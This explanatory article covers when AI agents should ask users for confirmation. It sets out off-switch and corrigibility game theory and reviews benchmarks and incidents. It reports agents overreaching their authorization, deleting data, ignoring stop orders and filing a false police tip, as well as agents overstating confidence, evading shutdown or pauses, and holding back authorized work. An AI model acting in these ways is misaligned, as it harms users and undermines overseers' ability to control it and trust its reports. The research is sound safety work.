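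The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. Most dealt with errors through what Zhou and colleagues call the confirm, diagnose, correct and redo cycle. The user checks whether the current result is right. If it is wrong, she goes back to the last state she approved and inspects each step until she finds the first mistake. She then tells the agent how to correct it, and the agent redoes the work from there. Checking more often means spending more time on confirmation, but it shortens diagnosis and leaves less work to redo.

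Let T(i, j) be the expected time to finish a task of N steps when the user has verified the first i steps and will next check after step j. Let V(i) be the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible j, with V(N) = 0. Then:

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error from i+1 to j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. If each step k succeeds with probability p(k) when the earlier steps are right, the chance that the first error is at m is p(i+1) × … × p(m−1) × (1 − p(m)). The last term is V(m−1) because the user then knows that every step before m is right and continues from there.

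A dynamic programme solves this by working backwards from the end, so it has already calculated the later values that each earlier one depends on. In Zhou and colleagues' example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step or check. They leave out correction time because the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

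With four steps verified, only a final check remains. It takes one unit, and 15% of the time the user also needs one unit to diagnose the error and one to redo the step before checking again. The expected remaining time is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), or about 1.53 units. With three steps verified, checking after step 4 would take 3.06 units in total and waiting until step 5 would take 2.39, so waiting is better. Repeating this comparison back to the first step puts the checks after steps 2 and 5, with an expected time of 7.5 units. Checking after every step would take 9.0, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. The check after step 2 is worthwhile because the first two steps are unreliable and the agent builds on them.

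If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, the user has one verified step, and the next check moves to after step 3.

### What the study of 48 people found

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

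Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People confirmed more often but spent 38% less time on each confirmation, because they had fewer steps to review.

Both runs in each comparison contained an error in the same place, so the 13.54% saving applies to runs where something goes wrong. In an error-free run, extra checks only take up time. At the accuracy rates the researchers used, about a third of runs would be error-free, and the share would be much higher for more reliable agents. The model accounts for this by placing fewer checks when steps are more reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed checks at nearly every step when each step succeeded at most 70% of the time, but only one, at the end, when steps succeeded 99% of the time.

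The participants also compared the schedule only with checking at the end. The evidence that it beats other spacings comes from simulations, where it did slightly better than the best random schedule.

Several assumptions limit how well the method applies to real agents. Zhou and colleagues treat each state as clearly right or wrong, which suits a missing item in a shopping cart better than a hotel that is slightly too far from the conference. They also assume that the user catches every error when she checks, that one mistake makes every later state wrong, and that redoing the work can fix any mistake, and they count no loss other than time.

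Multiplying the step probabilities gives the exact chance that every step succeeds if each is the chance of success given that all earlier steps were right. Developers are more likely to have average success rates, which are safe to multiply only if errors are independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors in real agent runs were linked across steps. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed in 35% of runs if errors are independent, but in 90% if the steps always fail together. A schedule based on the wrong figure could contain far too many checks or too few.

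### Irreversible harm

The calculation is least trustworthy when the agent can't undo a mistake. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a check comes after the steps it covers, and the agent then redoes whatever was wrong. But an agent can't take back a message it has sent to the wrong person, so a check for that kind of action has to come before the action, however reliable the agent has been. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of estimated accuracy.

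Expected cost is also a poor guide to rare disasters. A 5% chance of losing $400 and a 0.01% chance of losing $200,000 both have an expected cost of $20, so the inequality gives the same answer for both. The traveller could absorb the first loss, but the second might bankrupt her. A developer can give ruinous losses extra weight in L, but then the answer depends mostly on a number that nobody can measure well. It is hard to choose any value of L for losing the only copy of someone's family photographs.

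### Losses to other people

Horvitz defined the value of an action as its value "for the user", so an agent that follows his definition exactly will ignore harm to anyone else. Suppose the assistant could move a meeting to fit the flight, with a 5% chance that the move is a mistake. A mistake would cost the traveller $10 and her colleagues $200. A review that always caught the mistake would prevent only 50 cents of expected harm to the traveller, which doesn't justify a $1 interruption. The interruption is justified if the agent counts everyone's losses, because the review would then prevent $10.50 of expected harm.

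Including other people's losses in L does not guarantee that a question will prevent them. The traveller may be happy to approve a change that suits her but inconveniences her colleagues. Even if she reads every word, her catch rate for that kind of harm could be close to zero. Her approval also does not mean that her colleagues have consented.

### Probabilities supplied by the agent

The rule is very sensitive to p when p is high. If the assistant reports 99.9% confidence in the $400 ticket, the expected loss is 40 cents and a $1 question isn't worth asking. But if the assistant is right only 90% of the time when it reports 99.9% confidence, the expected loss is $40 and the question is worth asking.

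Agents are often overconfident when they judge their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance that finished solutions to 100 coding tasks were correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but 22% of the solutions were correct. The corresponding figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar gap halfway through long tasks, when agents' average confidence was 77.05% and their success rate was 30.77%. Newer models may judge themselves better, and results on coding tasks may not apply to inferring what a traveller wants.

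Kaddour and colleagues almost eliminated the average gap for GPT-5.2 Codex by adjusting its estimates based on past results. But given one correct and one incorrect solution, the model had rated the correct one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The adjustment doesn't change that percentage, so an agent using the rule would still have little basis for asking about one action and not another.

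An agent may also gain from overstating p. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse a two-round game in which an agent earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. They prove that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation. They also told a language model playing the agent its true chance of success, and it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

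They calculated that this behaviour lost the user 68% of what she could have gained by delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, which she could not recover even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerated. A developer who uses the inequality therefore needs to take p from recorded outcomes that the agent does not control, and needs even more evidence to drop a question altogether.

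## Why a possibly misaligned agent should not decide alone when to ask

An agent that decides for itself when to ask has to estimate p, the chance that the user wants the action, from its own model of the user. If that model is wrong, p is wrong too, and the agent skips the question in the cases where the user's answer would have corrected the error.

Suppose the assistant booking the Lisbon trip doesn't know that the traveller looks after her daughter on Tuesday nights. It picks the Tuesday evening flight and is 99% sure of the choice, because nothing in its records counts against Tuesday. The missing fact causes both the bad choice and the high confidence. If the assistant had seen some sign of this in her calendar, it would have been less sure and might have asked. An agent that asks only when it is unsure will therefore not ask about mistakes it has no reason to suspect.

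Even a well-calibrated agent can make most of its mistakes on expensive and unusual purchases, which also have the fewest past outcomes to check against.

An agent can misjudge what a user wants because its assumptions are wrong, as well as because it lacks facts. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that standard methods for inferring goals from behaviour can guarantee exactly the right goals only if they correctly assume how much a person discounts the future and what her actions lead to. Slightly wrong assumptions will presumably give slightly wrong goals, but an agent can't use its assumptions to find out how wrong they are.

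### The off-switch game

Researchers study this problem with assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences, and the machine learns about them from her behaviour. Dias Ferreira explains that the machine's help depends on staying uncertain about her goal and not treating it as fixed.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small game of this kind to ask when a machine would let a person switch it off. The agent is considering an action worth U to the user. She knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

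- It can act at once, bypassing the user, which is worth U.
- It can tell the user what it proposes and wait. The result is worth U if she allows the action and 0 if she switches the agent off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Telling the user and waiting amounts to a confirmation request, with the off switch as her "no". If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the agent's incentive to ask is:

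Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected value of asking, and the second is the higher of the expected values of acting at once and giving up. The agent does best to ask when Δ is positive.

Suppose the user never makes a mistake, so she allows every action with a positive U and refuses every action with a negative one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is then never worse than acting at once or giving up, and is strictly better if the agent assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. This is because her refusals replace every negative U with zero. Compared with acting at once, asking avoids the expected harm of the bad cases, and compared with giving up, it gains the expected benefit of the good ones. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, neither of which can be negative.

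For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 90% and −40 with probability 10%. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the user refuses the action when U is −40, so Δ = 9 − 5 = 4. If asking the question reduces this value by 1, asking is still better by 3.

Suppose the agent wrongly puts the bad case at 1%. It values acting at 9.5 and asking at 9.9, so it calculates a Δ of 0.4. This is less than the 1 it subtracts for asking, so it acts without asking and gives up an average of 3 each time under the true odds.

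The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires that asking carry no penalty, as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when messages carry a penalty, an agent certain of the user's preferences never asks, even if the user never errs.

The game also makes the user's answer the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An assistant that can search the traveller's email has another source. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent's deference depends on what else it can find out, as well as on its calibration.

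### Users who make mistakes

Real users sometimes refuse good actions and allow bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a noisily rational user, whose chance of allowing an action is:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a larger β means more mistakes, the opposite of its meaning in the model of aisle-seat choices. The user makes mistakes most often when little is at stake. The table applies this formula to the same example, with no penalty for asking.

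| Agent's estimate of the bad case | User | Value of acting | Value of asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | Never errs | 5.00 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| 1% | Never errs | 9.50 | 9.90 | 0.40 |
| 10% (correct) | β = 10 | 5.00 | 6.51 | 1.51 |
| 1% | β = 10 | 9.50 | 7.23 | −2.27 |
| 10% (correct) | β = 30 | 5.00 | 4.41 | −0.59 |

When β is 10, the user refuses 27% of good actions and 98% of bad ones, and asking her is worthwhile. An agent that wrongly puts the probability of the bad case at 1% calculates that asking would do harm, so it would not ask even if answering took her no effort. When β is 30, she refuses 42% of good actions and 79% of bad ones, and an agent with the correct probability is right not to ask.

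If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive splits into two parts:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the user overrules the agent's best guess. The first part is the value of what her answer reveals, and it shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more certain. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. A very confident agent is left with almost nothing but the second part, so it treats her refusals as noise.

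A developer can't solve this by making the agent more uncertain about what the user wants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating its uncertainty made it more willing to ask but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The noisily rational model ties the user's two kinds of mistake together, although someone who clicks "yes" to everything makes only one kind. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of mistakes and any belief about U. They show that the agent's choice then depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chance that the user answers correctly in each case. For the choice between asking and acting at once, the result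 is the earlier rule for asking with c = 0. (The corollary printed in the paper has the wrong terms and could never hold, but the expected values in the proof of the main theorem give this result.)

All five numbers are the agent's own estimates, so it can also skip a question because it underestimates the user's judgment. Suppose the user in the example catches every bad action, and asking her takes no time or effort. Given the true odds, the agent should ask unless she wrongly refuses more than 44% of good actions. An agent that believes the chance of a bad action is 1% stops asking once it thinks she wrongly refuses more than 4% of good actions.

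Whether the agent defers to a person also depends on how it learns her preferences. Benavoli and colleagues simulated an agent that learns from comparisons, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter a person prefers. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, an agent that kept only its best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred to her, while agents that also tracked their uncertainty did in some cases.

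Forcing people to choose can distort what an agent learns about their reliability. Someone who can't rank two options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that such a person will look irrational to the agent. An agent defers less to someone it considers irrational, so it could learn to consult this person less if preferences are collected without a "can't say" option.

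### The case for letting a good agent decide

A well-informed agent can serve a careless user better by not deferring to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) generalizes the argument. In the paper's setup, a user gives orders, and the agent either follows each one or does what it thinks would serve her better. If the agent's model of her is correct, the best agent does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it does better unless she never makes a mistake. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, because an agent that always obeys is limited by the user's judgment.

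The advantage is eventually larger with users who make more mistakes, although the agent learns more slowly from them because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want. As the agent learns, it obeys less, until it follows only correct orders. Requiring obedience, like requiring approval, therefore works against users when they are mistaken, as when a traveller misreads 18:40 as 08:40 and refuses the right flight.

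Garber and colleagues show that deferring to the user can lead to a worse outcome even when she reasons perfectly, if the agent knows something she doesn't. In their File Deletion Game, the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the agent knows which one its deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code has a utility of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a utility of -1, but new code crashes the old system, for a utility of -5.

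If the agent always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code the agent has. She does best by refusing on the old system and allowing on the new one, for an average payoff of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. The two do better if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that if either party knows everything the other knows, that party can decide alone with no loss. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the user more information can make the best agent ask less.

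But the agent could tell the user which code it has. She would then allow both matching combinations and refuse the other two, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than either policy without the message. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer to the user without loss. This is not guaranteed when messages leave something out, and a slightly more informative message can make the best agent ask less often.

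These results are a serious objection to asking for approval of everything. When the agent's beliefs are accurate and the user answers carelessly, asking leaves her worse off. However, the results assume that the agent shares her goals and assigns accurate probabilities, both of which are in doubt when an agent may be misaligned.

### When the agent's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues simulated agents with wrong models of the features that determined a user's choices. Agents whose models lacked some of these features obeyed less than they should have, because they couldn't make sense of orders that depended on the missing features. Some did worse than an agent that always obeyed. If the traveller refuses a Tuesday flight because of childcare, for example, an assistant with no concept of childcare will take the refusal for a mistake. Agents whose models included irrelevant features obeyed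 more than necessary but still did better than an agent that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to catch gaps in the agent's model. The agent follows the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had been its only evidence. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues expect agents eventually to judge for themselves when to obey, but recommend erring on the side of obedience until then.

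A faulty agent can pass the trial. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that mistakes two actions for one. (CIRL is an early form of assistance game, and an incorrigible agent resists correction or shutdown.) Suppose the assistant records the traveller's choice as "the 18:40 flight" without noticing that the flight has a refundable and a non-refundable fare. She always buys the refundable fare, and the assistant always predicts "the 18:40 flight". Its predictions are all correct, so it passes the trial and then starts buying the non-refundable fare.

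Carey's main example is an agent with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which would make it treat a harmful outcome as a good one. The outcome is harmful in half of all cases, and the user loses 50 if it happens. The overall chance of this loss is therefore 5%, for an average loss of 2.5. The user gains at most 2 in any other case, so she would be better off without the agent.

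An instruction to shut down doesn't help the user if the agent is allowed to treat it as evidence, because the faulty agent still calculates that continuing is worth more. If the developer hard-codes the agent to stop when told, the user can get 1 when it works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. The earlier theorems don't apply to the faulty agent because they assume it draws the right conclusions from what the user does, and with the wrong reward function it won't, however many orders she gives.

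Even the hard-coded stop fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the stop works. Carey considers rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly offsets the loss from abandoning the task still fails if avoiding the shutdown button brings even a small benefit. Carey therefore wants a small, simple shutdown module, ideally with formally verified code, that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

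The nearest equivalent for confirmation is a pause built into the developer's software. If the pause covers the payment tool but not the browser, the agent can get around it by buying the same ticket through the browser.

An agent with its own goals may avoid asking even when its probabilities are right. Suppose training has led the assistant to value every completed booking b more than the traveller does. With the original odds and a user who never errs, its incentive to ask falls from 4 to 0.1 × (40 − b). If asking lowers the payoff by 1, the assistant stops asking once b exceeds 30. Above 40, it prefers to act without asking even if asking doesn't lower the payoff, because even the bad booking then has positive value to it. A calibration test would not reveal the problem, since the assistant correctly predicts what the traveller wants.

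*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that a person who tells an agent to shut down gives it credible evidence about what will happen if it carries on. An agent that cares about her preferences is therefore unlikely to be indifferent to evading the order. An indifferent agent must be badly confused about her preferences or largely unconcerned with them. This gives some reassurance about what agents do after a user says no, but an agent that never asks may never be told no. Confirmation also matters most for agents that are confused about the user's preferences or unconcerned with them.

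### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Developers could also make deference a goal in itself, so that it doesn't disappear when the agent becomes confident. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible side effects.
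5. Do the task well.

The first objective scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or shutting down. Its weight is so large that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. The agent therefore waits even when it is certain and expects the user to make mistakes. Nayebi proves that this holds whether the agent or the user has more information. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task.

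This removes the dependence on p, but Nayebi's agent waits for approval whenever it can, so the design doesn't help a developer decide which actions the agent should ask about. Nayebi also proves that accepting human control and benefiting the user are logically independent, so an agent can wait every time and still leave the user worse off. To prove a benefit, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant user who refuses any action with a lower expected value than stopping. The testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands fell far short of that assumption.

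The guarantee also weakens if the agent learns its objectives imperfectly, because larger errors raise the bound on its failure rate. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave. If separate software pauses the agent to ask the user for confirmation, the pause doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, as long as neither the agent nor the attacker can alter that software.

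### Triggers based on consequences

Developers should therefore require confirmation based on what an action does, regardless of how confident the agent is. For example, the agent could be required to ask before making a payment the user can't recover or deleting a file she can't restore. Software outside the agent should determine whether an action can be undone from the tool call or a trusted record, such as an airline's fare rules. If the agent makes that judgment itself, the same mistake that made it confident can also lead it to label the action reversible and not ask.

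A developer can still use the agent's uncertainty by letting it add questions when it is unsure, but not skip required ones when it is sure. Under this rule, the assistant must ask the traveller to confirm the non-refundable Lisbon fare even though it is 99% sure. She sees "Tuesday evening" before she pays, and can refuse if she has a commitment the assistant didn't know about.

This doesn't mean every action needs approval. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a choice in which asking and stepping in both carry a penalty. In its simplest version, with two possible situations, the best agent asks only when the user might need to stop it.

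A developer can apply the same reasoning without trusting the agent's confidence. Suppose the developer pessimistically assumes that one action in five is unwanted, that the user catches half of those and never refuses a wanted one, and that a question costs $1. Ten questions then prevent one mistake on average, so asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $10. An unwanted private calendar reminder that the user can delete in a second costs far less than that, so the agent can add one without asking, even if it is wrong about the user far more often than it thinks.

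## Checking whether agents ask when they should

A developer who requires an agent to ask before permanently deleting a file still has to test whether it does. The test has to count unnecessary questions as well as failures to ask, because otherwise an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score.

### Judging a proposed action

The easiest method is to show a model a proposed action and have it choose what to do next. The benchmark DelegationBench (Pochampally, October 2026) has 156 such scenarios. Each one gives an instruction, some context and a proposed tool call. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Each of ten models judged every scenario five times.

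Most of the scenarios come in matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in a single feature. There are 48 pairs, 12 for each of four features. In one pair, the proposed call either moves the thumbnail image in the downloads folder to the Trash or deletes it permanently. A model that takes reversibility into account should act more often when the call moves the image to the Trash.

| What differs in the second version | Change in how often models act (percentage points) |
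|---|---|
| The user asked for something narrower | −78.3 to −100 |
| The action can't be undone | −16.7 to −63.3 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65.0 |
| Other people will see the result | +1.7 to −16.7 |

The results in the two middle rows are rough, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the flawed pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes fell from 41.7 to 12.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose to 100.

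Evaluators more often report how often a model agrees with human annotators, but Pochampally shows that this measure can be misleading. A three-line keyword rule asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the annotators' answer 69.1% of the time, a higher rate than all but two of the models achieved, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models responded in the intended direction in 45.8% to 70.8% of pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it shows only that a high agreement score is possible without attention to what matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement among the models, 73.4%, but raising the stakes never changed how often it acted.

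The format of the test can also affect how often a model acts. Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to the models in five equivalent formats, for example with the options in a different order or with no options at all. Changing the format shifted how often a model acted by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8, the least affected model, and by as much as 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, the most affected. An assessor who tries only one format could therefore mistake an effect of the format for caution.

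The human answers used as the reference are also weak. The three student annotators agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act (0.543 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Seven scenarios had no majority answer, and 70 of the other 149 were split two to one. Any one student agreed with the other two on 73.8% to 79.8% of scenarios, so the best model's 73.4% is about the highest score one could expect. The scenarios are short and synthetic, and the evidence for each feature in the table comes from only three families of situations.

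### Acting with tools

Pochampally then turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks. The models received 15 simulated tools, had to choose their own actions, and could always ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had chosen to when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user something in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 40.0% and 6.7%.

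The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, because several things changed at once. The tasks never mentioned permission, so a menu that includes "ask for permission" may prompt a model to consider it. A model can also choose a milder action that doesn't require asking. Milder actions probably explain only part of the drop, since the models called the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of tasks, and two reviewers estimated that about 95% of those calls did what the original proposal described.

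A given model was more likely to call the tool in scenarios where it had said it would act. But the models that were most cautious when judging scenarios were not the most cautious when using tools, so a buyer comparing two agents needs to observe how both use tools.

Models were much better at deciding whether to act or ask when they were given explicit rules. Pochampally gave three models written policies and tested them on cases where the policy determined the right decision. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The three models also made no mistakes on 17 decisions adapted from a customer-service benchmark, where they had working tools. The errors in the other tests therefore seem to come from difficulty working out what a user has permitted,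 and a developer can prevent many of them by stating the rule. However, these tasks were short, and the rule was in plain view.

### Overreach in complete tasks

A stronger test gives the agent a whole job and the means to take an action the user did not authorize. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks expanded from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. Each task has criteria for success and a list of unauthorized actions. In one task, the user wants the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but along the way it uses her account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

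Four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, attempted every task in three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). They took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The rate was nearly the same among successful runs, at 19.1%, so completing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authorization. More reasoning made no difference overall. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to unauthorized actions more often than malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings (23.5% against 17.6%), so a test that contains only attacks will miss much of the problem.

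Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorized. They built the tasks around known failures and added pressure to overstep, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. But they counted only the unauthorized actions on each task's list, so they may have missed others.

Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. It may still reflect the situations in which agents chose to ask, because they were not randomly assigned to ask. The simulated user was also close to ideal, since it always answered and was instructed to refuse anything unauthorized. When agents overreached despite asking, they presumably asked about one thing and did another,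 or ignored the answer.

Coding agents have shown similar behaviour on harmless requests. Qu and colleagues asked four products to tidy a folder that held two pieces of junk, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four deleted the passwords. Across 500 scenarios, OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on which product it ran in, so an assessor has to test the product and not just the model inside it. The products differ in more than whether they ask, so asking may not account for the whole gap.

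Their method for selecting scenarios is worth copying. They ran three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one reckless, and kept a scenario only if the reckless agent set off more traps than the cautious one. They logged both shell commands and the agents' built-in file tools, since an agent can edit a file without using the shell.

*SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios meant to bring out this behaviour, found it in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks across four products and five models. The highest figures come from UnderSpecBench, which gives coding agents deliberately vague requests. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) reports that between 55.8% and 67.8% of UnderSpecBench runs crossed at least one boundary, for example by changing the wrong target.

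### Holding back authorized work

Serdar and Mertayak found almost the opposite with their own benchmark. They gave models 106 descriptions of the moment before a workplace agent acts, along with all the relevant evidence, and asked them to choose whether to proceed or hold. Holding included asking for approval. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models held back authorized work 28.1% of the time and let unsafe work through 1.0% of the time.

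Many of the scenarios come from public scandals. In one, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients using a method that a legal review found unlawful, and all 30 combinations correctly held off. In the reverse scenario, the agent has one notice to send, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and due process, but 24 of the 30 still held off. In a scenario modelled on the Apple Card controversy, none of the 30 approved a credit-limit increase that had passed every fairness check.

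If an agent made these errors in real work where 95 of every 100 actions were authorized, it would stop about 27 times unnecessarily and 5 times with good reason, and users would soon learn that its questions rarely matter.

The 28.1% figure relies on Serdar and Mertayak's own labels for what counts as authorized. By the majority vote of three other raters, it rises to 41.1%, but the gap between the scandals and their mirror images shrinks from 34.6 points to about 4. Serdar and Mertayak also can't rule out that the scenarios in which the agent should proceed were harder. And the models only judged described actions, which Pochampally found makes them more cautious than when they act. Results like these can therefore coexist with frequent overreach in complete tasks. The same model might hold back a described action despite clear permission, but take a similar one without asking halfway through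 a job.

*SudoBench* (2026) tests whether models carry out authorized requests and refuse unauthorized ones. It pairs one of each, and a model passes only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. Without information about who had authorized what, models could not tell the two requests apart. They carried out both in 55.2% of pairs and passed 5.8%. Labeling where each piece of text came from raised the pass rate from 6.2% to 49.6% in cases where the source was enough to determine the right response, such as those with planted instructions. Most of the remaining failures in these cases were on authorized requests, of which models completed only 58.0%, while they refused 91.2% of the unauthorized ones.

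If an agent asks for confirmation too often, an evaluator should check what information it can see before retraining it, because it may have no record that the user already gave permission.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an agent she had connected to her email, in posts reproduced by Willison (2026). She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

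The screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what was going on, then telling it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note about clearing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

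Yue saw all of this happen, but she inferred the cause. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary in a step called compaction. Yue wrote that her instruction had worked well on a small practice inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the instruction was lost in the process.

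This explanation is plausible and fits the difference between the two inboxes. But the larger inbox also meant a longer task, with more chances for the agent to go wrong in some other way. To confirm the explanation, someone would have to check that the instruction was missing from the text the model received after compaction. If it was still there, the agent disregarded it, and that problem would need a different fix.

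Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on during the next three minutes, because Yue's orders to stop were new messages, not the older one that was lost. The software may not have passed her messages to the model until it had finished a batch of commands, or the model may have read them and continued, and the screenshot is consistent with both explanations.

Her practice run was a reasonable test, but it left out the condition that mattered. A better test would use a mailbox of realistic size, continue past at least one compaction, and only then give the agent a reason to delete something. The tester should also send a stop message in the middle of a batch and count how many actions run before the agent stops.

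### Instructions with gaps

An agent can also fail to follow an instruction it still has. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or accessed data that required a token or a fee.

In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip claiming to have seen someone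 in the area. Anthropic found out on 28 September.

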